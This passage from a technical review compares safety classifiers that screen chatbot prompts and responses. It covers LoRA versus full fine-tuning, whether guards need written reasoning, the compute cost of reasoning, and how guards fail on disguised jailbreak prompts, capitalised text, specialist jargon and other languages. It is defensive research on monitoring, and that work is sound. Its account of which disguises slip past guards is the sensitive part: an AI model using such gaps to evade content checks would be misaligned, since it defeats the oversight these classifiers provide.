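Alderete and colleagues cite research suggesting that the gap between parameter-efficient methods and full fine-tuning narrows as models grow, which gives some reason to expect LoRA to do well on larger guards. But Biderman and colleagues found large gaps with seven billion weights, so size alone doesn't remove the difference, although their tasks were much harder than choosing between "safe" and "unsafe".

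The LoRA guard from Ghosh and colleagues doesn't settle whether LoRA matches full fine-tuning. They trained it for three or four passes with rank 16, a scale factor of 2 and a starting learning rate of 0.0001, and the paper gives no results for other rates. Given how much the Ettin encoder gained from a lower rate, the published scores could understate what LoRA can do with Aegis 2.0, or the rate could already be close to ideal.

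The controlled study's result is also limited in scope because the team used one mainly English dataset, judged only prompts, and tuned only the learning rate, leaving the rank, scale factor and number of passes fixed. Ettin comes in matched pairs from 17 million to one billion weights, so repeating the experiment across sizes would be a low-compute first step towards testing larger guards.

### Would synthetic labels change the result?

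Alderete and colleagues trained on the human labels for prompts in Aegis 2.0, so their experiment doesn't test whether LoRA and full fine-tuning respond differently to labels from a language model. Ghosh and colleagues varied the source of the response labels, but trained every guard with LoRA. The two studies used different models and tasks, so combining them can't answer this question.

The question matters most for response classification. Alderete and colleagues found human response labels on only 4,682 of the 30,007 rows in the released training files, so a developer who trains a response guard on this data depends heavily on the jury's judgement.

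LoRA may cope better with wrong labels than full fine-tuning, because a model can fit a random error only by memorising the particular text, and LoRA restricts how much the model can change. Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA restrained the model more than weight decay or dropout did. But an adapter with eight million weights can still memorise a few thousand wrong labels if training continues long enough. With a single pass through the data, neither method has much opportunity to memorise them.

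LoRA's restriction probably offers even less protection against systematic errors, such as a jury consistently marking harmful answers as safe when they open with an apology. A guard can reproduce this error by learning one simple rule. Low-rank updates are well suited to simple rules, but full fine-tuning could learn this one just as easily, so there is no strong reason to expect either method to avoid the error.

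An experiment could settle whether synthetic labels widen the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Researchers would train guards with each method, once on human labels and once on synthetic labels for the same responses. They would need to search the learning rate separately for each of the four groups and test all the guards on human labels. If full fine-tuning led by one point with human labels and by three with synthetic ones, the synthetic labels would have widened the gap by two points.

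Such an experiment needs stable training because it compares two differences, which combines the random variation of all four groups. The LoRA encoder had a standard deviation of two points at its conventional learning rate. With 15 seeds per group, that would give a 95% interval of about 2.1 points in each direction. The tuned encoder's standard deviation of 0.65 points would reduce this to about 0.7. Choosing a good learning rate first would let the same number of runs detect an effect one third as large.

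## Does a guard model need to be large or to write out its reasoning?

A guard model that only sorts messages into harmful and harmless probably doesn't need to be large or to write out its reasoning. When Na removed the written reasoning from a guard's training and kept the model and data the same, accuracy didn't change. An encoder with fewer than 400 million weights did slightly better. There is less evidence for text unlike the training data and for policies that combine several conditions.

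### How GuardReasoner learns to reason

A reasoning guard writes out its reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before it gives its verdict. For *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained three such guards from Llama models with about one, three and eight billion weights. They expected the reasoning to make the guards more accurate, easier to check and better at recognising new kinds of harm.

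Existing safety datasets contain labels but no reasoning, so the team had GPT-4o write reasoning for 127,544 labelled examples. Of these, 86,759 came from WildGuardMix and the rest from BeaverTails, Aegis 1.0 and ToxicChat. Na, who later used the public copy, counts 127,465. The team gave GPT-4o each conversation along with its correct labels, and it wrote an average of 3.6 short steps to justify those labels.

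In the first training stage, the guard learns to write its reasoning and then its verdicts, using the same loss as for any generated verdict.

The second stage concentrates on difficult examples. The team ran the guard several times on each training example, with some randomness in its output, and kept the examples on which it was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. They paired a right answer a⁺ with a wrong one a⁻, each including its reasoning, and trained the guard to prefer the right one. This method is called direct preference optimisation, and its loss for one pair is

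L = −w log σ(β[log (P(a⁺)/P₀(a⁺)) − log (P(a⁻)/P₀(a⁻))]),

where P₀ is the probability the guard gave the answer before this stage. The loss falls as the guard makes the right answer more likely and the wrong one less likely. The constant β controls how far the guard may move from its starting point, and the weight w runs from 0.8 to 1.2, with higher values for examples the guard got wrong more often. The team used between 14,000 and 23,000 pairs, depending on the model.

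The largest GuardReasoner averaged an F1 of 84.09 out of 100 across prompt classification, response classification and refusal detection, compared with 81.96 for WildGuard, 78.62 for GPT-4o with step-by-step instructions, and 63.25 for Llama Guard 3 8B. The paper reports a lead of 5.74 points over GPT-4o, but the scores in its table differ by 5.47. General chat models were also at a disadvantage because the team counted every item they declined to process as harmful or as a refusal. Without step-by-step instructions, GPT-4o declined 36.8% of the requests.

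To measure what the reasoning added, the team also trained the same models on labels alone:

| Training | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only, WildGuardMix | 74.32 | 73.61 | 78.89 |
| Labels only, all four datasets | 74.71 | 72.74 | 67.48 |
| Labels and reasoning, all four datasets | 81.01 | 81.94 | 83.34 |
| The same, plus the second stage | 81.98 | 82.61 | 84.04 |

The table can't show how much reasoning adds to a well-trained guard, because something probably went wrong in training the label-only baseline in the second row. Measured against that baseline, reasoning appears to add 6.3 points for the smallest model and 15.9 for the largest. But adding three datasets cut the eight-billion-weight model's label-only score by 11 points, and its F1 for detecting refusals fell from 87.65 to 56.57. A model with more weights and more data shouldn't lose that much. A difference in the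 recipe or in how the team handled missing refusal labels could explain the drop.

### What happens when the reasoning is removed?

Na repeated the comparison on the same corpus with Llama-3.2-1B, the base of the smallest GuardReasoner, which has 1.24 billion weights. One version learned to write the reasoning and then the verdicts, and the other learned to write only the verdicts. Everything else was the same, including the order of magnitude of training: one pass through the data, with three seeds for each version. Na also trained two other models:

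| Model | Weights | With reasoning | Labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, a decoder | 1.24 billion | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5-base, an encoder with a decoder | 220 million | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| LeanGuard, an encoder | 395 million | – | 82.90 |

On the Llama model, the two versions score almost the same. The paper reports standard deviations of at most 0.4 points across seeds, so a 95% interval for the difference extends at most about 0.9 points in each direction. That rules out a benefit of six points, though half a point is still possible.

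The label-only version also scores 6.7 points higher than GuardReasoner's own label-only baseline, which used the same base model and nearly the same training data. This supports the suspicion that the baseline was badly trained. The released GuardReasoner-1B scores 82.05 in Na's tests, 0.63 above the label-only version, but its developers trained it for three passes over the data and then added the second stage.

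Reasoning lowered T5's score by seven points. A small model can make mistakes in its reasoning and then base its verdict on them. Na treats this result only as supporting evidence, because T5 may have particular trouble generating long answers.

Two omissions weaken the Llama comparison. The paper doesn't say clearly whether these runs used LoRA or full fine-tuning, and it doesn't report separate searches for the best learning rate with and without reasoning. Its conclusion also extends the finding to models with three billion weights, but at that size Na only compared the released GuardReasoner-3B with the LeanGuard encoder and didn't train a model on labels alone.

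Six of the 13 tests also come from datasets whose training portions are in the corpus: one each from ToxicChat, Aegis and BeaverTails, and three from WildGuard. Because the average gives larger tests more weight within each task, these six account for about 70% of the final score. The result therefore mainly reflects performance on kinds of text found in the training data.

### Does the guard decide before it reasons?

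Na suggests that the reasoning makes no difference because the guard's verdict is fixed before it writes the reasoning. Sampling the reasoning repeatedly and taking the majority verdict changed the verdict on only 5.08% of inputs.

Stable verdicts are weak evidence for this explanation, because a guard may reach the same verdict every time and still need its reasoning to get there, just as someone may get 408 every time they multiply 17 by 24 on paper and still need the paper. A stronger test would compare, item by item, the verdicts the same guard gives immediately with those it gives after reasoning.

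In a second experiment, Na trained a simple linear classifier to predict the verdict from the decoder's internal state just before it, then applied the classifier to states from earlier in the reasoning. The classifier's average confidence that the text was harmful was about 0.67 both near the start and at the end. This suggests that much of the decision is made early, although the average could also stay flat if confidence rose for some texts and fell for others.

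The training data give a reason to expect this. GPT-4o had the correct labels when it wrote the reasoning, so GuardReasoner learned from justifications of known answers rather than attempts to find them. A guard can imitate such text well by first recognising the answer and then justifying it.

### What does the reasoning cost?

Na estimates the cost of a reasoning guard with |θ| weights that writes T tokens of reasoning, relative to an encoder with |φ| weights, as at least

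(T + 1) × |θ|/|φ|.

With 100 tokens of reasoning, GuardReasoner-1B would use about 317 times as much compute as LeanGuard (101 × 1.24/0.395). The paper describes the difference as about 100 times, which roughly accounts for the extra tokens but not the difference in model size. GuardReasoner-1B actually writes an average of 254 tokens per query, which raises the ratio to about 800.

But the formula assumes that the decoder processes the whole input again for every new token. Ordinary software stores the intermediate results and processes only the new token. For an input of 200 tokens and 100 tokens of reasoning, the decoder then processes 300 tokens, while the encoder processes 200. After accounting for the difference in model size, the decoder needs about 4.7 times the encoder's computation, rather than 317 times.

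Computation isn't the same as time, because a decoder has to write its tokens one after another. Liu and colleagues timed their guards on a single H100 graphics processor, with software designed to process many queries efficiently:

| Model | Tokens written, labels only | Tokens written, with reasoning | Time, labels only | Time, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 19 | 254 | 8.4 ms | 26.6 ms |
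| 3B | 20 | 258 | 10.5 ms | 30.3 ms |
| 8B | 17 | 260 | 13.9 ms | 35.8 ms |

With reasoning, these guards wrote about 13 to 15 times as many tokens but took only about three times as long. These are average processing times, and a user waiting for one message can face a much longer delay. At 5 ms per token, for example, 254 tokens take about 1.3 seconds.

The length of the output can affect a guard model's speed more than the size of the model does, as in the timings of ShieldGemma and Qwen3Guard described earlier. A developer with a slow guard could therefore shorten its output before looking for a smaller model.

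Reasoning also makes training more expensive. The eight-billion-weight GuardReasoner took 30.5 hours of processor time over its two training stages, compared with 21.3 for the version trained on labels. GPT-4o wrote the reasoning used in training, and a developer who changes the safety policy may have to pay for new reasoning as well as new labels.

### A reason written after the verdict

Alderete and colleagues found a way for written reasons to help without slowing the guard down. They trained the 400-million-parameter Ettin decoder to write its verdict first and a one-sentence reason afterwards. The reason can't influence a verdict that the guard has already written, so it can help only by changing what the model learns during training. Once the guard is deployed, the operator can stop it after the verdict.

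Ministral 3 8B wrote the reasons for the training prompts in Aegis 2.0 after seeing the human labels. For a question about traffic congestion, for example, it wrote that the user is making a neutral request for traffic information to plan a journey. The reasons had to be specific to their prompts, and in a check of 50, none would have made sense for another prompt with the same label.

With LoRA, adding the reason raised balanced accuracy by 4.0 points, from 78.7% to 82.7% (95% interval 2.6 to 5.4). With full fine-tuning, it rose from 81.3% to 82.6%, but the interval for that gain just includes zero. With the reason added, the two methods were about equally accurate, and the 90% interval for their difference lies within the two-point equivalence margin. Alderete and colleagues had predicted that LoRA would gain less than full fine-tuning, because a small adapter would have more trouble learning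 to write a whole sentence.

There is moderate evidence that reasons help LoRA more than full fine-tuning. After training on the full dataset, the gain from reasons is 2.7 points larger with LoRA (interval 0.9 to 4.6), but with less training data the interval includes zero. Even the full-dataset difference is not significant under the stricter of the two corrections for the number of comparisons the team made.

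### What in the reason helps?

A longer answer gives the model more tokens to learn from, whatever they say. To separate this effect from the content of the reason, the team replaced the reasons in the LoRA decoder's training data in three ways:

| Text after the verdict | Balanced accuracy | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.7% | – |
| The same fixed sentence every time | 78.2% | None |
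| A reason written for another prompt, with any label | 80.3% | 42% |
| A reason written for another prompt with the same label | 81.1% | 60% |
| The prompt's own reason | 82.7% | 100% |

The fixed sentence was as long as an average reason, so length alone doesn't explain the gain. Agreement with the verdict doesn't explain all of it either, because reasons from other prompts with the same label agree with the verdict but don't produce the full gain. The prompt's own content seems to matter, but even a reason that may contradict the verdict produces some of the gain. The middle results are so close to the adjacent ones that a shift of less than half a point could change how the team classified them. The team also used a later version of its software for the three replacements.

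The biggest doubt about the 4.0-point gain from reasons is that the version without them was trained at LoRA's conventional learning rate, which was probably too high for this decoder, as it was for the encoder. Halving the rate raised the score without reasons to 80.4%, which reduces the gain to 2.3 points, with a 90% interval from 1.2 to 3.5. The team didn't retrain the version with reasons at the lower rate, so the gain with both versions well tuned could be smaller or larger than 2.3.

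The replacement reasons also show little or no gain over the better baseline, the verdict alone at the lower learning rate. Reasons with any label score 80.3%, no better than that baseline, and reasons with the same label score only 0.7 points above it.

Part of the benefit may therefore come from indirectly correcting the learning rate. The optimiser limits the size of each training step, so if the model also has to learn an unpredictable sentence, that sentence takes up part of each step and the verdict changes more slowly than it would if learned alone. The decoder learned the fixed sentence within a few hundred steps, after which the sentence would no longer have this effect, but the reasons from other prompts remained hard to predict throughout training.

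This is an inference from the published results. It would explain why LoRA gained more than full fine-tuning and why unrelated reasons helped at all, but not why the prompt's own reason helped most. Alderete and colleagues suggest more generally that LoRA may depend more on a training signal that continues to the end. Tuning the learning rate separately for each type of target would test both ideas.

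### Can both results hold?

Na found that reasoning adds nothing, while Alderete and colleagues found that including a reason adds two to four points. They put the reason in different positions and used different models and tuning, so both results can be right.

In Na's experiment, the guard writes its reasoning before its verdict. Training on the reasoning may teach the model something, but in use the verdict also depends on what the guard has just written, which can contain mistakes, so the two effects could cancel out. A reason written after the verdict may still help in training, but it can't affect the verdict in use. Alderete and colleagues cite Wadhwa and colleagues (2024), who found that on other tasks, explanations placed after the answer worked better than explanations placed before it for every model and dataset tested.

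The Ettin decoder also had more room to improve than Na's decoder, which has three times as many weights and trained on more than four times as many examples. With that many labels, adding explanations may help little. The Ettin decoder's baseline also used a poor learning rate, which left more room for any change to help.

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by training three versions of the same decoder and tuning the learning rate for each. The first would write only a verdict, the second a reason and then a verdict, and the third a verdict and then a reason. If the reason's position matters, only the third version should beat the first.

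Even the improved Ettin decoder's result is not strong evidence that a simple guard should write out its reasons. The Ettin encoder, which has the same number of weights and the same pretraining data, reached 84.6% with full fine-tuning and no written reasons.

### When could reasoning be worth the cost?

A written reason can help a person review a guard's decision. If the guard blocks a customer's message, the reason can show which part triggered the block and which rule the guard applied. Na accepts this benefit but suggests running a fast encoder on every message and generating an explanation only when someone requests it.

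Such an explanation may be persuasive without having caused the verdict. In Alderete and colleagues' experiment, a simple classifier could recover the verdict from the explanation alone about 97% of the time, even with words such as "unsafe" hidden. The explanations therefore agreed with the verdicts, but they can't have caused them because the model wrote them afterwards.

The GuardReasoner paper shows how this can mislead. Three annotators relabeled cases in which GuardReasoner disagreed with the original label, and they could see its verdict and explanation as they did so. After these corrections, the largest GuardReasoner model's average F1 on prompts rose from 81.09 to 89.92, while Llama Guard 3's rose only from 68.47 to 69.37. Some original labels were surely wrong, but the annotators reviewed only GuardReasoner's apparent errors, so every changed label turned one of those errors into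 a correct answer. They also read only GuardReasoner's explanations. A fairer review would include items on which the guard agreed with the label and would hide the explanations.

The case for written reasoning is stronger when the policy has several steps. For example, a pharmacy's assistant might be allowed to discuss doses only with a verified pharmacist, only for drugs on an approved list, and never after the user has mentioned an overdose. The guard has to find three facts in different parts of the conversation and combine them. Writing down each one gives it intermediate results to work from.

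The usual tests don't require a guard model to be large or to write out its reasoning. Na found that a single direction in the encoder's internal state, which amounts to one weighted sum, separates harmful from harmless texts with a ROC-AUC of 0.926. Since one sum nearly solves the task, step-by-step reasoning can add little. Na expects reasoning to help more with combined rules or policies that require the guard to look something up, but hasn't tested this.

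Reasoning guards trained by reinforcement learning might also behave differently from GuardReasoner. Developers reward these models when their reasoning ends in the right verdict, so the models can find steps that help them decide instead of copying justifications. *RSafe* (2025) describes a guard trained this way, whose reasoning is meant to help it handle attacks and new kinds of harm. OpenAI also used reinforcement learning for gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons about a policy written by the operator. Na's experiment doesn't cover either guard. OpenAI's published scores compare gpt-oss-safeguard only with other reasoning models, so they don't show how well it would do without reasoning.

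### How much does size add?

LeanGuard's encoder has a third as many weights as GuardReasoner-1B and scores 0.85 points higher in Na's tests. It also scores 0.4 points above the published result for GuardReasoner-3B. At two bytes per weight, it needs about 0.8 GB of memory, which is small enough for a phone or a robot.

The encoder also takes fairly little compute to train. It still scored 81.43 when trained on a quarter of the corpus, and it matched GuardReasoner-1B when reading only the first 512 tokens of each input. Most of the test texts are short or contain the important part early, so a guard for long conversations may need a longer window.

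Na's main comparison leaves out the eight-billion-parameter GuardReasoner, whose published average of 84.09 is 1.2 points above LeanGuard's. A longer training run raised LeanGuard to 83.37, narrowing the gap to 0.7 points. The larger guard's remaining lead could come from its size, its reasoning or its longer training. A well-trained label-only version of the same model would help separate these explanations, but the GuardReasoner paper's version is the baseline that probably went wrong.

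Part of the small guard's success comes from using an encoder. Na's comparison can't isolate this effect because LeanGuard's encoder and the Llama decoder were pretrained differently. The Ettin encoder and decoder avoid that problem. With full fine-tuning and a classification head, the encoder's balanced accuracy was 3.9 points higher than the decoder's (95% interval 3.3 to 4.4), a larger gap than any between LoRA and full fine-tuning in the same study.

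### Other small guards

Zaratiana and colleagues compared GLiGuard, the small encoder described earlier, with six much larger decoders on five prompt tests, using macro-averaged F1:

| Guard | Weights | Average F1, prompts |
|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 7 billion | 89.4 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 88.0 |
| GLiGuard | 0.3 billion | 87.7 |
| NemoGuard | 8 billion | 84.6 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 82.5 |
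| ShieldGemma | 27 billion | 69.6 |

The sixth, Qwen3Guard, is missing from this table. The two largest guards listed have the lowest scores, but this doesn't mean that larger size lowers scores. ShieldGemma was built for only four kinds of harm, so it will miss others that the tests include. GLiGuard was trained on WildGuardMix, which is also the source of one of the five tests. The table does show that the choice of training data and policy can outweigh a very large difference in size.

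GLiGuard's developers report up to 17 times lower latency and 16 times higher throughput than the larger guards, but GLiGuard is only about three times as fast as ShieldGemma, which gives one-word answers.

Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026), in *Do Encoders Suffice?*, tested even smaller guards for response classification. They fine-tuned Ettin encoders with 150 million and 400 million weights on responses from 16 chat models, with labels from a majority vote of seven automatic judges. These are their results for responses from four newer models, with speeds for one text at a time:

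| Guard | F1 | Share of harmful responses missed | Share of responses flagged | Typical time per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ettin, 150 million weights | 0.547 | 42.2% | 4.8% | 16 ms |
| Ettin, 400 million weights | 0.449 | 14.6% | 13.4% | 20 ms |
| Llama Guard 4, 12 billion weights | 0.385 | 65.8% | 3.5% | 917 ms |

The larger encoder misses far fewer harmful responses, and the paper concludes that it is better at catching attacks that split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. But it also flags nearly three times as many responses as the smaller one. Its ROC-AUC is 0.929, against 0.939 for the smaller encoder, so it is no better at ranking responses overall, and its higher recall probably comes from a stricter threshold.

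The F1 scores warrant caution because the source of the test labels is unclear. According to the paper, the labels come from two public benchmarks and apply to prompts, although the guards classify responses. Most of those prompts were written to draw out harmful answers, so most of the test set should be labelled harmful. But the published precision, recall and flagging rates imply that only about 5% is. If the labels instead came from automatic judges, the encoders may have an advantage, because they were trained on similar labels.

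The encoders' speed advantage is clearer, though the test probably exaggerates it. Processing eight texts at a time, the smallest encoder handled 245 texts per second, while Llama Guard 4 handled only 1.3. At the machine's rental price, a million texts would cost about $25 with the encoder and $4,700 with Llama Guard 4. The machine had older V100 GPUs, and processing texts together hardly sped up Llama Guard 4, which suggests the setup didn't suit it. The encoders can also run on an ordinary CPU that rents for $0.25 an hour.

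Large guards remain in use despite these drawbacks. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) includes Llama Guard 4, which Meta made by pruning a larger chat model, and a 2025 Nvidia guard that still uses LoRA on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model.

A developer can also use a small guard and a large one together. Jeon and colleagues suggest checking every text with a small encoder and sending only difficult cases to a larger model, much as OpenAI does before it runs Safety Reasoner. If the larger guard uses 100 times as much compute per text and receives 5% of the texts, the two together use six times as much compute as the encoder alone, instead of 100 times. The larger guard can't correct every mistake, though, because it never receives the harmful texts that the encoder classifies as safe with high confidence.

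## How well do guard models handle text unlike their training data?

Guard models often do much worse on prompts from other sources than on held-out prompts from their training dataset. In the most careful test, small guards trained on Aegis 2.0 beat a much larger general-purpose model on Aegis prompts, but were worse than that model at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones on other datasets. Other studies find weaknesses in specialist fields, other languages and long conversations, but do less to rule out other explanations.

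### Three outside datasets

Alderete and colleagues tested their 400-million-weight Ettin guards on three safety datasets that other teams had collected independently of Aegis 2.0:

- WildJailbreak tests whether a guard can see through a disguise. The team drew 15,000 of its synthetic prompts, some plain and some disguised, with harmful and harmless prompts of each kind. A guard that flags every elaborate role-play fails on the disguised harmless prompts.
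- OR-Bench tests for false alarms with harmless prompts that look harmful. One asks for a film scene in which a scientist runs hypothetical experiments ethically and safely. The team used 15,000 of these, plus 655 toxic prompts to check that a guard doesn't avoid false alarms simply by flagging nothing.
- ToxicChat, the collection of logged chatbot traffic, is the closest of the three to ordinary use.

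Aegis 2.0 also contains jailbreak templates, so the guards had already seen disguised prompts in training. WildJailbreak tests whether they can handle new disguises.

### Small trained guards and a large prompted model

For comparison, the team used Ministral 3 8B Instruct, a general-purpose model with eight billion weights. It had no training on Aegis 2.0, only an instruction to answer "unsafe" if the prompt requests harmful content and "safe" otherwise. In a second version it also gave a reason, and in a third the team compared its scores for the two words. The first three columns show balanced accuracy:

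| Guard | Aegis 2.0 | WildJailbreak | ToxicChat | OR-Bench, harmless prompts flagged | OR-Bench, toxic prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder with head, LoRA | 78.0% | 54.5% | 75.4% | 61.7% | 78.4% |
| Decoder with head, full fine-tuning | 80.8% | 56.5% | 77.1% | 53.3% | 72.4% |
| Decoder, generated verdict, LoRA | 78.7% | 55.7% | 76.8% | 66.0% | 81.8% |
| Decoder, generated verdict, full fine-tuning | 81.3% | 57.7% | 77.8% | 45.7% | 73.9% |
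| Decoder, verdict and reason, LoRA | 82.7% | 69.0% | 84.5% | 29.1% | 88.4% |
| Decoder, verdict and reason, full fine-tuning | 82.6% | 68.7% | 86.3% | 34.2% | 93.0% |
| Encoder with head, LoRA | 82.6% | 63.8% | 79.1% | 37.9% | 89.0% |
| Encoder with head, full fine-tuning | 84.6% | 69.6% | 82.4% | 27.1% | 92.7% |
| Prompted 8B, verdict | 76.8% | 77.7% | 80.2% | 2.6% | 94.7% |
| Prompted 8B, verdict and reason | 77.1% | 73.2% | 78.3% | 2.0% | 93.1% |
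| Prompted 8B, word scores | 78.9% | 77.9% | 84.0% | 2.6% | 94.7% |

On WildJailbreak, the weakest trained guard is barely better than guessing, and the best scores 3.6 points below the worst version of the 8B model. On OR-Bench, the trained guards flag 27% to 66% of the harmless prompts, while the 8B model flags 2% to 3%. All three versions of the 8B model also catch more toxic prompts than any trained guard, though by as little as 0.1 points. On ToxicChat, the two groups' scores overlap, and both decoders trained to write reasons beat every version of the 8B model.

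Accuracy on Aegis is also a poor guide to how a particular training run will behave on other datasets. For the fully fine-tuned encoder, the standard deviation across seeds was 0.4 points on Aegis but 8.8 points for false alarms on OR-Bench. Two guards that differ only in their seed could therefore score almost the same on Aegis while one blocks far more harmless prompts than the other.

Cutting off long prompts explains little of the encoder's deficit on WildJailbreak, because the encoder read up to 256 tokens of each prompt and the 8B model read up to 211. The 128-token limit may have hurt the decoders that generate a verdict, since 81% of the disguised harmful prompts are longer than that. But the decoders with reasons had the same limit and scored 11 to 13 points higher.

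The 8B model is only a reference point because it is about twenty times larger than the Ettin models, comes from another model family, and was built to handle images as well as text. Its pretraining data may also have included some of the test prompts. The comparison therefore can't show whether the 8B model's advantage comes from size, broader training or the lack of fine-tuning on a narrow dataset. Fine-tuning the same model on Aegis 2.0 and testing it before and after would show the effect of the fine-tuning.

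### Why a new threshold doesn't close the gap

A guard that flags too many harmless prompts might just have its threshold set too low. To check this, Alderete and colleagues compared ROC-AUC, the probability that a harmful prompt scores higher than a harmless one.

Changing the threshold doesn't change how a guard model ranks prompts. If a harmless prompt scores 0.8 and a harmful one scores 0.6, any threshold low enough to flag the harmful prompt also flags the harmless one. A lower ROC-AUC means that more pairs of harmful and harmless prompts are ranked in the wrong order.

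It is still an average over all thresholds, so a guard with a lower ROC-AUC could do better at the particular threshold an operator wants. The team therefore also set each guard's threshold to catch the same share of harmful prompts as the 8B's verdicts, then compared false alarms. These are the results for the fully fine-tuned encoder, which raised the fewest false alarms of the trained guards that output a score:

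| Dataset | ROC-AUC, 8B | ROC-AUC, encoder | Harmless prompts flagged, 8B | Harmless prompts flagged, encoder at equal recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 0.903 | 0.773 | 4.9% | 20.4% |
| OR-Bench | 0.994 | 0.918 | 2.6% | 30.0% |
| ToxicChat | 0.951 | 0.925 | 6.9% | 4.4% |

On the first two datasets, the encoder flags four and eleven times as many harmless prompts as the 8B model at equal recall, so changing the encoder's threshold doesn't remove its deficit. The encoder appears to lead on ToxicChat because the team counted the 8B model as wrong on the 3.5% of prompts where it gave no usable verdict. On the remaining prompts, the 8B model flags 3.9% of the harmless ones and the encoder flags 6.4%.

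The 8B model isn't strong against disguised requests either. It catches about 60% of the harmful prompts in WildJailbreak, a figure calculated from its balanced accuracy and false-positive rate.

### When the test follows another policy

A guard can score lower on another dataset even if it applies its own policy perfectly, because the dataset's labels may follow a different policy. Suppose the test labels mark 73 of 1,000 chat messages as toxic, but the guard's policy permits 20 of those and forbids 30 of the other 927. The guard's verdicts would match the labels on 95% of the messages, yet its recall would be 73%, its balanced accuracy 85% and its F1 0.68.

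The same problem affects the 8B's score on Aegis 2.0. Prompts there are labelled based on the whole conversation, so a harmless question with a harmful answer counts as unsafe. The trained guards could learn this rule from thousands of examples, but the 8B's short instruction doesn't mention it. OR-Bench may instead favour the 8B, because language models wrote and filtered its prompts, and another language model may classify the same prompts as harmless.

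The results also depend a lot on what the labels mark. Alderete and colleagues scored a fourth dataset, the Do-Anything-Now forum posts, whose labels mark jailbreak templates rather than harm. On these posts, the trained guards with a classification head had a ROC-AUC of about 0.82 to 0.83, as good as or slightly better than the 8B model's 0.81. About a third of the posts also appear in the Aegis training data, which may have helped.

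A guard model can seem to fail completely on new text when the test measures something the model isn't meant to detect. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that a detector with 184 million weights scored a perfect F1 on a test set that overlapped with public data, and zero on 200 prompts it had not seen. The paper concludes that the detector had memorised its examples. The zero may instead reflect a difference in task. The detector is meant to recognise attempts to hijack or jailbreak a model, but the second test measures whether it catches harmful content, and a harmful request in plain words may contain no such attempt.

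Tests that change the text but not its meaning avoid this ambiguity. When Alderete and colleagues put the Aegis test prompts in capitals, every trained guard lost 8 to 23 points of balanced accuracy. The fully fine-tuned encoder fell from 84.6% to 75.3%, and the fully fine-tuned decoder with a head from 80.8% to 57.6%. Capital letters don't make a harmless prompt dangerous, so these are errors under any policy. The guards had evidently learned to rely on features of ordinary spelling that a user can change by accident.

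### Larger guards on unfamiliar prompts

Larger guards also raise false alarms on harmless prompts. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), WildGuard, which has seven billion weights, wrongly flagged 23% of a set of harmless prompts with dangerous-looking words, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. Llama Guard 3 flagged 5% and Llama Guard 4 flagged 7%. But both did worse than WildGuard on tests that mix harmful and harmless prompts, so a developer needs both kinds of test to judge a guard.

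Developers also train guards on many public collections, so a public benchmark may contain prompts from a guard's training data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten guards from seven organisations and reports a 57.2% fall in performance on new prompts that didn't come from public benchmarks. The paper tentatively attributes the fall to training on benchmark prompts. New prompts can also be harder or follow another policy, so the fall alone doesn't prove that explanation.

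### Finance, medicine and law

A guard model can miss harmful content if it can't interpret the specialist terms used. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset valuations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's assumed value to allow for risk, so hiding one can mislead investors.

The team collected 2,646 technical terms from Wikipedia and had GPT-4o write harmful and harmless prompts about them. Three other language models labelled the results. The team then trained its ExpGuard model on 56,653 items, about a third of them from the three specialist fields, and tested it on 2,275 more. The table compares F1 on this specialist test with the average on public safety benchmarks:

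| Guard | Specialist prompts | Public benchmarks, prompts | Specialist responses | Public benchmarks, responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpGuard | 93.3 | 85.7 | 92.7 | 78.5 |
| ExpGuard without specialist training data | 85.3 | 85.1 | 92.0 | 77.9 |
| WildGuard | 84.4 | 84.2 | 77.4 | 78.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 71.1 | 78.9 | 84.2 | 66.8 |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion weights | 17.3 | 68.4 | 9.3 | 58.0 |
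| OpenAI moderation service | 0.5 | 36.7 | 0.6 | 33.4 |

The specialist data helps with prompts. Removing it lowers ExpGuard's score by 8.0 points, which is most of its lead over WildGuard. The data makes little difference for responses, where ExpGuard still leads WildGuard by 14.6 points without it. That lead must come mainly from something else, perhaps the way the team made and labelled the responses. Mistral-7B wrote the compliant answers and Gemma-3-27B wrote the refusals for both training and testing, so ExpGuard was tested on the same two models' styles it was trained on.

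The table doesn't show that general guards as a group fail on technical language. WildGuard's averages on specialist text are close to its averages on public benchmarks, although it scores only 62.8 on medical responses. ShieldGemma and OpenAI's service may score very low partly because their policies don't cover many of the professional harms in this test.

Expert checking was also limited. Several co-authors who work in banking reviewed the financial labels and agreed closely with the language models (kappa of 0.89 for prompts and 0.98 for responses). But they were correcting existing labels, which tends to raise agreement, and no doctors or lawyers checked the medical and legal labels. Some labels are debatable. For example, a prompt about how to profit from different odds at several bookmakers is labelled harmful, although this isn't always illegal according to the paper's explanation.

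### Other languages

*X-Guard* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2025) presents a guard for 132 languages that translates text into English and then classifies it with a three-billion-parameter model. Upadhayay and Behzadan tested it on 500 responses, which they translated into the other languages to make more than 65,000 test items. Accuracy was 97.2% in English but 70.4% across all the languages.

The guard's translator caused part of this loss, because a classifier can't recognise a threat that has been translated into nonsense. The team traced low scores in several languages to specific translation failures. It had built the translator by fine-tuning a model that already supported about 50 languages. The translator scored 39.7 for those languages and 19.1 for the new ones on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference (higher is better).

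A guard that reads each language directly avoids this step but can still lose accuracy. Llama Guard 3 officially supports seven of the languages in the test besides English:

| Language | Llama Guard 3 8B | X-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| English | 92.4% | 97.2% |
| French | 87.2% | 70.4% |
| Spanish | 80.6% | 70.8% |
| Italian | 80.4% | 73.1% |
| Portuguese | 80.2% | 81.6% |
| German | 79.0% | 82.8% |
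| Thai | 75.0% | 81.0% |
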